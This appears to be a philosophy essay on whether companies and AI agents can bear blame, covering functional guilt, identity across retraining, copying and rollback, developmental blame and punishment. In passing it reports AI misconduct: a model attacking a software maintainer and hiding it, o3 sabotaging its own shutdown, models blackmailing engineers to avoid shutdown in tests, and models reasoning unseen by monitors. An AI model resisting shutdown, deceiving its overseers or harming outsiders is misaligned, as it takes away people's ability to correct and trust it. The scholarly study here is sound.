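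A language-model agent can answer a complaint within seconds, but the answer may not come from the agent that made the decision. Suppose a father writes to the retailer that the formula made his daughter ill. If his message goes to a customer-service chatbot that cannot reach the ordering agent, he has not addressed the agent that decided. If it does reach the ordering agent, an assessor still has to find out why that agent responds. It might withdraw the formula because the father has a claim on it, because its instructions give complaints a high priority, or because it yields to anyone who pushes hard enough. To test this, the assessor could send a similar demand that appears to come from a competitor who merely wants the product off the shelves. An agent that yields equally to both is easy to influence but does not recognize anyone's authority.

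An agent that passed this test would still not satisfy Fenoglio, but his objection concerns its place in society, not whether it has feelings.

### What would count as guilt in a model

The functional reply is the most likely to carry over to AI because it doesn't rely on members' feelings. If the ordering agent left the contaminated formula on sale and a child became ill, an assessor could look for the same pattern that Björnsson and Hess describe in their chemical company example.

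| What guilt does | In the chemical company | Evidence to look for in the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registers a wrong as one's own | The board accepts responsibility after an investigation | It admits fault when the records support this and rejects a false accusation |
| Keeps attention on the wrong | A consultant studies what went wrong | It checks later safety warnings without a reminder |
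| Leads to costly repair | The company starts an expensive cleanup | It warns customers and withdraws the stock, though this leaves the shelves empty |
| Changes future conduct | Care for the environment becomes normal practice | It becomes more careful with other products too |
| Does not depend on self-interest | The company's policy is to make amends even at a loss | It does the same when nothing suggests that anyone is watching |

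An apology alone would be very weak evidence, because the training text is full of apologies and a model can write one for something it never did. Mythos 5 fails most of these tests. It kept attacking the software maintainer despite facts that usually led it to call the attack harmful when asked, and in the original test it disguised what it had done. People sometimes hide what they did because they feel guilty, but they also do so just to avoid getting caught.

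It also matters who produces the change. If the agent writes "check safety notices first" in its memory file and follows the note, the note could serve some of the functions of guilt, as a new policy does in a company. But if the retailer writes the note, it is the retailer that has learned the lesson. Shoemaker's automatic penalty has the same limitation. A developer could make an agent shut itself down and report every harm it caused, but this would show the developer's commitment rather than the agent's, since the developer chose the mechanism and bears its cost.

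Researchers can study a model's internal activity as well as its behavior. Fenoglio describes experiments in which Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and measured how this affected what the model reported about its own state. Models showed a limited ability to detect such changes, but it was highly unreliable and depended on the context. A model's statement that it feels guilty is therefore poor evidence about its internal processing, and even weaker evidence about any feeling.

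A similar experiment could test for functional guilt. Researchers would look for a pattern that appears when the model recognizes its own wrongdoing, then strengthen or suppress it and see whether the model's efforts to repair the harm change. They would need to rule out a pattern that merely represents the idea of guilt, which would presumably also appear when the model reads *Crime and Punishment*. If suppressing the pattern stopped the repairs but left the apologies unchanged, the apologies and the repairs would have different causes. Even a clear positive result would show only that something in the model functions as guilt does, which would satisfy Björnsson and Hess but not Véliz.

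### What psychopathy shows

People with psychopathy seem to provide a natural test of whether responsibility requires emotions, because they can reason and talk fluently but have little empathy or guilt. Some philosophers argue that people with psychopathy cannot be fully responsible for their wrongs. If that is because they lack moral emotions, companies and AI systems would seem to have the same excuse. Joel Bakan has argued that many corporations fit the profile of a psychopath.

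Philosophers disagree about what people with psychopathy are responsible for. Shoemaker thinks they may be cruel and deserve disdain for it, but do not merit anger because they lack the necessary empathy. Attributionists such as Piovarchy have less reason to excuse them, since a cruel act can express an objectionable judgment whether or not the agent feels guilt. Until this dispute is settled, the case of psychopathy can't support the claim that responsibility requires emotions.

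Morrison and colleagues draw a different lesson by comparing psychopathy with autism. Shoemaker argued in earlier work that some autistic people who do not empathize in the usual way can find another way to work out what morality demands, and then act on it. Morrison and colleagues conclude that people with psychopathy lack the ability to recognize other people's authority, and that the usual emotional responses are not essential. The comparison suggests there is more than one way to come to care about a moral demand. But autistic people have feelings, including painful ones, so the comparison does not show that an agent could do so without any feelings.

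People with psychopathy are conscious. They can feel pain and enjoy hurting others, so the disorder shows that consciousness is not enough to make someone respond to moral reasons, but it does not show whether consciousness is necessary. People with psychopathy lack both the feeling of guilt and its functions. Björnsson and Hess and their critics disagree about an agent that has the functions without the feeling, and no human patient is a clear example of such an agent.

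The comparison with psychopathy is more useful as a warning about how to assess an AI system. Someone with psychopathy may give excellent answers about right and wrong in an interview and ignore them outside it. Mythos 5's answers were likewise better than its conduct. But psychopathy is a lasting pattern across many parts of a person's life, whereas a model may behave well in short conversations and badly in long tasks. One incident is therefore not enough to call a model psychopathic.

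## Checking that the agent blamed is the agent that acted

An apology for contaminated formula means little from an agent that had nothing to do with the formula. Courts seldom have to ask whether a human defendant is still the agent who acted, because the defendant has the same body at the trial as on the day of the crime. The question is harder for companies, which merge, split up and replace their staff, and for AI systems, which a developer can retrain or copy overnight.

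### Why blame needs the same agent

Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, starts from what he calls the identity principle, which says that only whoever committed a crime should be punished for it. Philosophers have accepted some version of this principle since John Locke discussed it in 1694.

Accountability is easier to pass on than blame. A dead man's debts may come out of his daughter's inheritance, but nobody blames her for his crimes. Pettit distinguishes thinking an agent responsible from holding it responsible. We can still think a dead captain responsible, but we can't hold him responsible, because he can't answer us, apologize or do better.

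A harder question is whether the wrongdoer must also be unchanged. "I'm a different person now" is a common reply to an accusation, and Diamantis thinks it often carries moral weight if the speaker has lost the attitudes that led to the wrong. But few people mean it literally. A man who has given up violence can apologize to someone he beat up ten years ago, and the apology makes sense only because he is the one who did it. His reform may be a reason to forgive him, but it is no reason to think someone else did it. An assessor should therefore ask separately whether the agent still exists and whether it still has the fault.

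### How a company persists

French points out that a conglomerate outlives its members, so its identity does not depend on them. His theory suggests that it depends on the company's internal decision structure. On this account, a company remains the same as long as its organizational chart and rules continue, even if it changes them through its own procedures.

Diamantis compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced its worn parts until none of the originals remained, while an admirer collected the old parts and rebuilt the ship from them. In the corporate version, a firm's former employees all meet again and found a new business. Nobody would charge that business with the old firm's crimes, and the decision-structure account gives the same answer.

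Diamantis proposes that a present company is identical to a past offender if and only if it retains the trait that caused the crime, which he calls the criminal essence. This might be a culture of meeting sales targets by any means, or a gap in the procedures meant to prevent lawbreaking. The present company must have inherited the trait from the offender, so an unrelated company with the same trait is not guilty of the crime.

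He bases the proposal partly on experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. In one scenario, a school in Nazi Germany stops teaching Nazi ideology and teaches ordinary academic subjects instead. Participants were more likely to judge that a group had lost its identity when it fundamentally changed a bad trait like this. This is fairly weak support, because people who call it a different school may mean only what the reformed man means.

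### Turnover, a merger and a reform

Suppose a carmaker's bonus scheme leads its engineers to cheat on emissions tests. Thirty years later, every employee from that time has left, but the scheme is still in place. On all these accounts, it is the same company. Diamantis cites supporting research that found new employees adapt to an organization's rules and culture, so staff turnover seldom changes how it behaves. He allows that replacing large groups of employees at once might make a difference.

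If the carmaker instead merges with a more careful firm, French's point about members doesn't help, since the merged company has members from both. On the decision-structure account, the answer depends on whose rules survive. On Diamantis's account, the offender survives if the bonus scheme does, and may no longer exist if the other firm's procedures replace it. Diamantis has to explain how two companies can both be identical to the merged one without ever having been identical to each other. He answers that companies extend through time as roads extend through space, and two roads can share a stretch without being the same road.

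The accounts differ most on reform. Suppose the carmaker keeps its name, staff and factories but abolishes the bonus scheme and hires inspectors with real power. On the decision-structure account, the company that cheated has improved, but on Diamantis's account it no longer exists, and punishing its successor would punish the innocent. He sees this as an advantage because it would give companies a strong reason to find and fix their faults. He considers the objection that a company could commit a crime, keep the profits and then reform, and replies that it could do this only once, since a complete reform would remove the tendency to do it again.

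A company with two faults raises a further problem. Suppose the carmaker also bribed officials because of weak accounting controls, which it has not fixed. On Diamantis's proposal, today's company would be the same company as the one that bribed but not the one that cheated, although a single company did both. He could say that two companies shared the same offices all along, but it is much simpler to say that one company has reformed in one respect. His proposal works better as a rule about when to punish a company than as an account of when it is the same company. He intends it only for criminal law, and acknowledges in *Corporate Identity* that existing legal doctrines reflect a different view of identity from the one most people find intuitive.

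### What can change in an AI system

An AI agent has fewer parts than a company, but people can change each of them faster.

| Part | Typical change | Closest change in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer retrains or replaces the model | Replacing the whole staff at once |
| System prompt | The operator rewrites the instructions | Issuing a new policy manual |
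| Memory | The operator or the agent edits or deletes notes | Altering the minutes |
| Tools and permissions | The operator adds or removes them | Changing who may sign contracts |
| Name | The developer or operator renames the product | Rebranding |

An agent's name is the least reliable guide to whether it is the one that acted. The company that owned the Herald of Free Enterprise had a new name by the time prosecutors charged it. A name can also stay the same when something important has changed. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, discuss the chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed a code update independent of the model, but the apology appeared under Grok's name. If xAI was right, the offender was the model combined with the faulty code, and the model without that code is a different combination.

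Some changes are easy to miss. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites a user's report that resuming a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, does not restore a custom system prompt. An agent resumed this way would have its old records but not its old instructions. A small retraining can also have large effects. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on examples of insecure code began to give violent and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. An assessor therefore can't assume that a minor update leaves the agent's character unchanged.

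### What might bear the blame over time

The running combination of model, instructions, memory and tools was the best candidate for the agent at a single moment, but we can track it over time in several ways. Beckmann and Butlin ask which of the things associated with a language model might be a mind, and their candidates can also be candidates for blame.

The agent could be the conversation, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls a thread and which continues even if the provider switches to another model. It could be the running instance, one model working on one conversation, which ends when the model changes. It could also be the set of weights, which may be used in thousands of conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin add the character, a stable set of values and traits that a model can take on. They leave open whether a character is confined to one conversation or exists wherever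 the same model displays it.

They argue that a change of model usually brings a new mind, because the new model gets the text of the conversation but not the internal states behind it. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it," the model represented the word "rabbit" before it began writing. If another model took over after the first two words, it would have to form its own plan and might end with "habit" instead. A company's plans are easier to hand over because they are mostly in documents and in the minds of staff who can explain them.

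A small, preliminary experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a conversation log might not reveal a change in a model's character. They took a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine" and altered the stored internal traces of its earlier answers without changing the text. They then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a language model every time, whereas without the alteration it had called itself a ghost every time.

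Asking a model what it is would not establish whether it is the agent that acted. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five different conceptions of themselves, including as a set of weights, a single instance and a whole family of models. Each conception has its own criteria for what the model can survive. If training can determine which conception a model adopts, a model's statement that "that was an earlier version, not me" is weak evidence that a different agent is to blame.

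### Harm in March, a complaint in July

Suppose that in March the retailer's ordering agent leaves contaminated baby formula on sale, and a girl becomes ill. In June the developer retrains the model, and the retailer moves the agent to the new version, keeping its instructions, memory file, tools and name. In July the girl's father complains. We can assume for the sake of argument that the March agent was fit to be held responsible.

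| Account | Is the July agent the one that acted in March? |
|---|---|
| Survival through changes of members (French) | It can be, since replacing what fills a role need not end the agent |
| Decision structure | Yes, since the instructions, permissions and records continue |
| Criminal essence (Diamantis) | Only if the trait that caused the harm survived the retraining |
| Conversation | Only if the July agent is continuing the same conversation |
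| Running instance | No |
| Weights | No, if any change to the weights makes a new set |
| Model family | Yes |
| Character | No, if a character belongs to one conversation or one version of the model |

The model family is too broad to blame because models within it can behave differently. Mythos 5, for example, was far more likely than Mythos 5.1 to attack outsiders in the simulated security challenges. For an agent with a long-term job, the running instance is too narrow. If the ordering agent starts as a new instance each morning and reads its memory file, no existing agent would be responsible for what it did wrong yesterday.

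To apply Diamantis's account, the assessor can restore the records from March and give them to the new model. If the new model also leaves the formula on sale, the trait has probably survived. The fault may lie in the instruction to keep the shelves full, which nobody changed in June, or in a tendency of the model that retraining did not remove. If the new model withdraws the formula, the assessor still has to check that it also withdraws products in other dangerous situations, since the developer might have trained it on this incident.

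The decision-structure account seems right that something important has continued, but the July case is harder than it suggests. The model makes all the agent's judgments, so replacing it is like replacing every employee of a firm overnight and leaving the new staff the minutes of past meetings. Such a firm could still read what it had done and make amends, and so could the July agent if its memory file records the decision about the formula. If the retailer had also deleted the file and rewritten the instructions, little would connect the two agents except their name.

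The corporate model is most helpful when the replacement is gradual. Suppose the developer had made twenty small updates between March and July, each leaving most of the agent's habits in place. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a corporation persists in law even after every part of it has been replaced. So a long series of small updates excuses an AI agent no more than staff turnover excuses a company. But new employees usually learn from old ones by working alongside them, whereas a new model may get only notes from its predecessor.

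### A thousand copies

Now suppose the retailer runs a thousand copies of the agent, one for each store, and they are identical until March. Then one copy receives the supplier's warning and leaves the formula on sale. The other 999 receive no warning, but any of them would have done the same if warned.

That is a good reason to fix all of them, just as a carmaker recalls every car with the same faulty brake, but not to blame them all. Someone who would have taken a bribe but was never offered one is not guilty of bribery. On the running-instance and conversation accounts, only the copy that received the warning did wrong. The same is true on the decision-structure account if each copy keeps its own records and decides alone.

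On Diamantis's account, it matters when the copying happened. The 999 copies have the same bad trait as the offender, but they did not get it from the offender, so they are not identical to it. If the retailer had copied the offender and its memory file in April, each new copy would have inherited the trait from the offender. Diamantis allows a company that splits in two to survive as both successors, so all these copies would share the blame for the one wrong. A company split, however, divides the staff and assets, and neither half is a perfect duplicate of the original.

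Anyone who identifies the agent with its weights, or with a character that exists wherever the model displays it, has to say that one agent did wrong in one store while behaving well in 999 others. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer called Chanda exists as several uploaded copies working in parallel, none aware of the others. It is natural to call them all Chanda, but if one sabotaged a machine, it would be unfair to punish another that was working elsewhere. Each copy makes its own decisions. This weakens the possible reply that we don't excuse a thief's left hand because the right one took the money, since the thief's hands carry out a single decision.

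Arbel and colleagues give a different reason to treat copies as one agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter her. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both to deter either. They conclude that the law should count AI agents by their goals. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. In a variation, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of the model. This suggests that some models may treat a surviving copy as a continuation of themselves.

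This may be a good way to decide whom to deter, but blame requires more than a shared goal. If two strangers want the same man dead and only one kills him, the other is not a murderer. If the ordering agents had agreed to ignore safety warnings, the others would share the blame because of the agreement.

### Restoring an earlier version

A company can repeal a policy, but it can't return to the state it was in last February, because its employees remember what has happened since. An operator can restore an AI agent's February weights, instructions and memory within minutes. The restored agent would have the same bad trait as the agent that left the formula on sale, but no record of leaving it there. Because its state predates the harm, it is more like one of the 999 innocent copies than like an offender with amnesia. The retailer could therefore remove the agent that did the harm without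 correcting the bad trait.

Rollback also undermines Diamantis's reply about companies that reform just to escape punishment. The retailer could run a reckless agent while it was profitable, switch to a careful one when a complaint arrived, and bring back the reckless one afterwards. It could repeat this as often as it liked, so it makes more sense to hold the retailer responsible for the switching.

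Stored versions can help an assessor too. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, defend a way of shutting down dangerous AI systems that saves their weights and state instead of deleting them. They are concerned with safety and the rights that future AI systems might have. But if the retailer had saved its agent this way in March, the father could take his July complaint to the agent that made the decision instead of to its successor.

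### Whether a swarm can be to blame

Many AI systems now work as swarms, in which copies start, divide up a task and disappear. Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that this makes AI systems even less suited to natural personhood, the status that gives human beings their inalienable rights. They think this status requires an enduring subject of experiences, and that present systems, even if conscious, would not have the right kind of consciousness. Hoel adds in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) that AI systems are easy to copy, so if they could vote, their votes would soon outnumber human ones.

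These are strong reasons not to give a swarm the rights of a person, but they do not show that a swarm can't be responsible. A company also consists of many individuals who come and go, and few people think it has experiences of its own. If French and Pettit are right that a company can deserve blame, a responsible agent need not be an enduring subject of experiences. People who agree with Véliz that moral agency requires feeling will reject this, but they would deny that a single AI system is a moral agent for the same reason. Deserving blame also does not bring a right to vote, since courts convict companies even though companies cannot vote.

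Hoel and Aguirre's objection succeeds against a swarm with no organization. A thousand store agents that never communicate are only an aggregate in French's sense, so the blame belongs to each one that did wrong. But if they shared a memory file, followed one procedure for recalls and checked new decisions against earlier ones, the swarm could persist as a company does while individual copies start and stop. It would be a candidate for blame over the formula if its shared procedure had led the copy to ignore the warning and it also met the other conditions for responsibility.

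Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form for swarms, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp." AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Only acts carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. If an A-corp had run the retailer's ordering, the father could bring his complaint against it in July regardless of which copies had acted in March or what had happened to them since.

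Hoel objects that an AI system running a company would in effect acquire all the rights that companies have accumulated over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Legislators could reduce this danger by giving A-corps fewer rights than other companies, though Hoel expects AI systems to use almost any rights to gain more.

The certificate would settle whose act it was legally, but not whether the A-corp was a single agent with goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to make A-corps into such agents, because an A-corp that gives control of its money to AI systems with conflicting goals will tend to waste it and fail. That is plausible in the long run, but such an A-corp could do a great deal of harm before it went bankrupt.

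## Holding an agent responsible so that it becomes fit

Pettit thinks that holding an agent responsible before it is fit to be held responsible can sometimes help it become fit. This developmental rationale could matter a good deal for language-model agents, which on the evidence so far only partly meet several of the criteria.

### The teenager's party

Pettit imagines parents who let their teenage son host a party and tell him they will hold him responsible for any damage his friends do. They know he can't yet reliably control a house full of teenagers. But because he expects to answer for the damage, he may choose his guests more carefully and send a drunk friend home. In a few years he may do this without a warning from his parents.

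Pettit distinguishes developing an agent's fitness to be held responsible from deterring it. Parents who threaten to stop their son's allowance may change what he does on Saturday night. The developmental aim is to give him the self-awareness and self-control that would make him a fair target of blame. One penalty can serve both aims, but a boy who breaks a vase and learns only to hide it has not developed in the sense Pettit means.

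Pettit extends the idea to groups that are not fully agents, such as a nation whose government acts in its name without any check from the people. He argues that blaming the people as well as the government gives the people a reason to find ways of controlling the government, and so to become a group that can answer for what it does. He even applies the idea to pupils who make no decisions as a group. If their teacher announces that all of them will be responsible for any bullying, they may organize against bullies. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit defend a similar rationale for holding group agents responsible.

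The rationale depends on a prediction, which can be wrong. For example, the pupils might respond by agreeing to keep quiet about bullying. Even if the prediction is correct, it gives us a reason to treat an agent as responsible but doesn't show that the agent already is.

### Blame as scaffolding

Pettit describes this treatment as suited to agents who are not yet fit to be held responsible, but McGeer (2018) argues in *Scaffolding Agency* that adults need it too. She regards the capacity to respond to moral reasons as a skill that comes in degrees, needs feedback from other people and can decay without it. Blame is one form of this feedback. She calls it "proleptic," meaning that it helps develop the capacity it presupposes.

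Suppose a woman tells a colleague that he humiliated a trainee in a meeting. If he sees that she is right, he may regret it and resolve to do better, and her forgiveness may make him more confident that he can. Or he may be indignant and reply that the trainee's mistake was dangerous and everyone had to hear about it. They then have to work out which of them missed something, and it may be her. Either way, one of them is likely to get better at noticing moral reasons.

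On McGeer's view, responsible agents need only be susceptible to this kind of influence, as long as they experience it as moral address. Pettit thinks the teenager is not yet fit and his parents treat him as if he were, whereas on McGeer's view he is already a responsible agent, though an unskilled one, if their blame can improve him in this way. Her requirement is weaker than List and Pettit's three conditions, but it still excludes a dog, which can learn from a scolding without taking it as a claim about how it ought to treat anyone. McGeer also suspects that human emotional sensitivities matter a great deal to how blame works on people. If so, an agent without feelings might need some substitute for them.

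### How blame can improve a firm

For blame to develop an agent, the agent has to register that others are holding it responsible. It must then care about this, or at least change because of it, and the change must carry over to new situations.

A firm can do all of this. Suppose a conveyor belt without a guard injures a worker in one of the retailer's warehouses, and the newspapers blame the retailer. The blame registers if it reaches the directors instead of stopping at the press office. Some directors may be ashamed and others may fear for sales, but either motive can lead them to vote for new procedures. The change generalizes if the new safety officer also inspects the forklifts and loading docks, and if her successor keeps her power to stop work. The retailer would then have gained the ability to notice a danger to its staff and act before anyone gets hurt.

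To improve a firm, blame only has to get it to use the moral understanding its members already have. Parents who blame a child can rely on the fact that children normally grow into responsible adults. An AI system has neither advantage, so the success of blame with firms and children is weak evidence that it would improve an AI system.

### Where blame goes in an AI system

If the father of the sick girl sends his complaint about the formula to the ordering agent, it may make the agent more careful for the rest of that conversation or lead to a note in the memory file. But the complaint changes the model itself only if the developer collects it and uses it in training.

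The developer therefore decides which complaints the model learns from. The retrained model may also be a different agent from the one the father blamed, depending on which account of identity is right. In that case a successor would learn from the complaint, whereas the teenager himself learns from being blamed for his party. This is no objection to the developmental rationale, which concerns future conduct, but it makes the father's complaint more like a defect report than a reproach.

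Training does at least change the model, which leaves the question of how far the change carries over.

### Training on answers and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied this with fictional situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. For example, the model might be able to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotage a competitor's research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests. The researchers then gave models various kinds of extra training and measured the rate again.

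| Extra training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Average of three | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | Average of three | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set of these (85 million tokens) | Average of three | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | Average of three | 22% | About 1% |
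| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories of AIs behaving well | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

Examples of the right choice had only a small effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. They worked much better when the answers explained why the choice was right. The advice was more efficient still, although in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only says what it thinks the user should do.

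Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behavior. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. In a further experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Learning to advise other people changed the model's own behavior, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a model moral judgment. The result also fits McGeer's view that useful feedback concerns reasons. But the kind of reasoning mattered. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%. The tests also cover only a few kinds of temptation, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that the tests miss.

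Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious method had narrow effects. Together, the findings suggest that broad improvement takes unusually good training. Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer two months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared.

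### Whether training is a way of holding responsible

Pettit remarks that we may be frustrated when a dog's training fails, but we don't blame the dog. Likewise, when we train a model, we could be shaping it without holding it responsible for anything. The training in the table consisted of examples, documents and stories, and didn't involve reproaching a model for something it had done.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes the contrast less sharp. Anthropic uses this statement of Claude's intended values in training, but wrote it with Claude as its primary audience, and several Claude models contributed to it. Anthropic is at least addressing Claude when it explains there how to act and why. Still, McGeer's indignant colleague could argue back and turn out to be right, whereas nothing a model writes during training will stop the change to its weights unless the developer has arranged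 for that. Anthropic also makes the final decision about what goes in the constitution.

Parents also have the last word with a toddler, and much of early upbringing is shaping. As the child comes to understand the reasons for what it is taught, parents gradually move from shaping the child to addressing it with those reasons. An experiment could look for a similar change in a model. Researchers would train one copy on good choices with the real reasons for them and another on the same choices with fluent but irrelevant reasons. If both copies improved equally, understanding the reasons would have contributed nothing. If only the first improved, and it also behaved better in unfamiliar cases where the same reasons apply, the training would be working at least partly through the model's understanding of those reasons.

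Kutasov and colleagues report one sign that a model can learn values without adopting them. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Similarly, a teenager might be able to recite the house rules but call them "my parents' rules".

Even if training worked through the model's understanding, it would be closer to teaching than to blame. In Pettit's sense, to blame someone is to take the position of a person who is owed at least an apology, and a developer can teach a model without taking that position. Public blame of a model might still lead its developer to train it better. But then the blame works because the company notices and cares about it, so the public could get the same effect by blaming the company.

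### Licensing only agents that are fit

List proposes that regulators license an organization to operate in a high-stakes setting only if it can first show that its procedures make it fit to be held responsible. An autonomous AI system would have to meet the same condition, or a legal representative would have to take full responsibility for it. In either case, regulators might also require assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation. List wants to prevent people from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it." Society would have to decide which settings count as high-stakes.

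List notes that his proposal resembles the developmental rationale, and both give people a reason to build agents that can answer for themselves. But the parents let their son host the party before he is ready, whereas List would require him to prove himself first or find someone to pay for any damage.

Requiring a license could be circular, because if agents become fit partly by practicing on real decisions and answering for them, a system that needs a license to practice may never qualify for one. Learner drivers avoid this problem by driving with a qualified person beside them. List's second option similarly allows a system to work under a representative's responsibility until it has a record to show the regulator.

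The other danger is that "fit" will come to mean "passed the test." McGeer describes a view on which being a responsible agent is like being fashionable. Accepted norms determine who counts, and nothing deeper could prove them wrong. A licensing test must not work like that, because a system can pass it and still be dangerous. Kutasov and colleagues' results show how a developer could improve a model's score by training it on situations like those in the test, without improving its conduct elsewhere. Regulators would need tests that developers have not seen, along with records of the model's ordinary work. What a model writes about its reasoning would be weaker evidence, since Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

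Such testing would be expensive, and regulators might have to repeat it whenever the developer updated the model. Transferring responsibility would usually be cheaper, so most companies would probably do that rather than try to show that their systems were fit. List also suggests strict liability where it is unrealistic to make a system responsible. Owners or operators would pay for any harm the system did, even if they were not at fault, as in the food industry. This would encourage them to make systems safer, but it would give them no particular reason to make systems that understand right and wrong.

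A transfer also can't do everything List's word "full" suggests, because a representative can take over the costs of what a system does but not the blame. List quotes Robert Sparrow's objection that an officer who must answer for everything an autonomous weapon does when he orders its use will sometimes be responsible for actions he could not control. The officer may deserve blame for using a weapon he knew to be unpredictable, but that is a different wrong from choosing to kill the people it killed.

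### Whether early blame is unfair or a pretence

It seems unfair to blame an agent for failing to do what it could not yet do. It is also unclear what such blame could achieve. If the teenager would have responded to a good reason, a calm explanation should be enough, and if he would not have, blaming him looks pointless.

McGeer thinks the capacity is often partly formed and that how others treat him helps determine how it develops, whereas the puzzle assumes that he either has it or lacks it. She also reinterprets what he deserves, asking not only whether he could have controlled the party that night but also whether he deserves feedback that would help him do better. She thinks withholding that feedback would fail to respect him as a person.

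This is a good defense of telling the boy that he let his parents down, but a weaker defense of making him pay for a ruined carpet, because he can deserve the feedback without deserving the bill. The parents can make the bill fairer by warning him beforehand and keeping it small. Pettit's group of pupils is a harder case, because a pupil who has never bullied anyone may share the penalty for bullying she could not prevent.

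It is less clear that early blame would be unfair to a current AI system, because that depends partly on whether anything can be bad for it. McGeer's defense is also weaker in this case. Feedback that disappears at the end of the conversation does not help the system develop, so withholding it hardly deprives the system of something it deserves.

The parents are easier to defend against the charge of pretence than the public is. They can truthfully say that they will expect their son to answer for the damage, without claiming that he is already a capable host, and he can understand why they expect it. People who declare that a model is to blame for a child's illness are making a claim about the model, and that claim is false, however useful, if the model is not yet fit to be held responsible. They could truthfully say that the model did something terrible and that its developer must train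 it to do better.

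## Blaming and punishing an agent that cannot suffer

Punishing an agent means imposing something unwelcome on it because it did wrong, which takes more than saying that it did something terrible. Perhaps nothing can be unwelcome to a company or an AI system that feels nothing. Even if the retailer's ordering agent has passed every earlier test and deserves blame for leaving the contaminated formula on sale, it is unclear whether deleting it, retraining it or taking away its permissions would punish it.

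### Blame, punishment and the choice of sanction

A woman can blame her brother for missing their father's funeral without punishing him, even if she thinks he deserves some punishment.

Criminal courts also separate the verdict from the sentence. A jury decides whether a driver is guilty, and then a judge chooses between prison, a fine and a driving ban. Pettit thinks these decisions call for different theories. He uses retributivism, the view that we should punish wrongdoers because they deserve it, to decide who is fit for punishment, and he chooses the sanction by its likely consequences. A judge who followed him would never punish an innocent driver, however useful that might be, but could give a guilty one a ban instead of prison because the ban would make the roads safer.

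If Pettit is right, punishing a company is fairly straightforward once it is fit for blame. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, the court could impose a criminal fine of $2.8 billion without asking whether the company would feel it. But many retributivists think that a sanction must also give the wrongdoer what it deserves, and that a sanction that fails to do so is not retribution, even if it does good.

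### The retributive argument against punishing corporations

Justice for criminals often involves suffering, but corporations cannot suffer (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). *Retiring Corporate Retribution* (Buell, 2020) develops this point into an argument, which Guha Krishnamurthi sets out in a review for Jotwell, a site about new legal scholarship.

1. Retribution gives a wrongdoer what it deserves, whether that is suffering, a setback to its interests or condemnation.
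2. Each of these counts as retribution only if the wrongdoer can experience it.
3. A corporation cannot experience anything.
4. So nobody can give a corporation the punishment it deserves.

Buell thinks a company's collective decisions can be blameworthy, and that blaming the company differs from blaming each person who took part. *Corporate Criminals and Punishment Theory* (2016) similarly holds that corporations can make moral judgments, so retributivism should be part of the case for punishing them. But it also concludes that courts can only harm corporations, not punish them, because corporations cannot suffer in the relevant sense.

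Granik (2026) reports that some scholars go further and argue that little would be lost if legislators abolished corporate criminal liability. Buell would keep it but give up retribution as an aim. He points out that since 1999 the US Department of Justice, in its guidance on corporate crime, has told prosecutors to weigh costs and benefits but has never explicitly told them to seek retribution.

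The second premise is the more questionable one. In O. Henry's story "The Cop and the Anthem," a homeless man called Soapy tries to get arrested so he can spend the winter in jail. If a judge jails him for theft, she has punished him, even though he is glad of it. Krishnamurthi raises the related case of someone who grew up amid extreme violence, on whom prison might not have the intended effect. Buell can reply that both people can at least experience losing their freedom. The examples show that a punishment need not cause suffering, but they don't show that a court could punish something incapable of any experience.

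Some legal scholars treat corporate punishment as a precedent for punishing AI. Bhargava and Velasquez quote Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that if criminal law can apply to corporations, which are abstract, it would be unreasonable to exempt AI systems, which simulate human attributes much better. If Buell is right, the precedent shows only that courts impose sanctions on corporations and call those sanctions punishment.

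### Interests without feelings

A defender of corporate punishment can reply that a company has interests despite having no feelings. It has property, a reputation and long-term plans, and a large fine leaves it less able to carry out those plans. People can also lose something without feeling the loss. If a trustee steals a woman's savings and she dies without finding out, he has still harmed her. Buell accepts that a court can set back a company's interests but denies that this is retribution. He could again point out that the woman was capable of experience, but this is less persuasive here because her loss didn't depend on anything she experienced.

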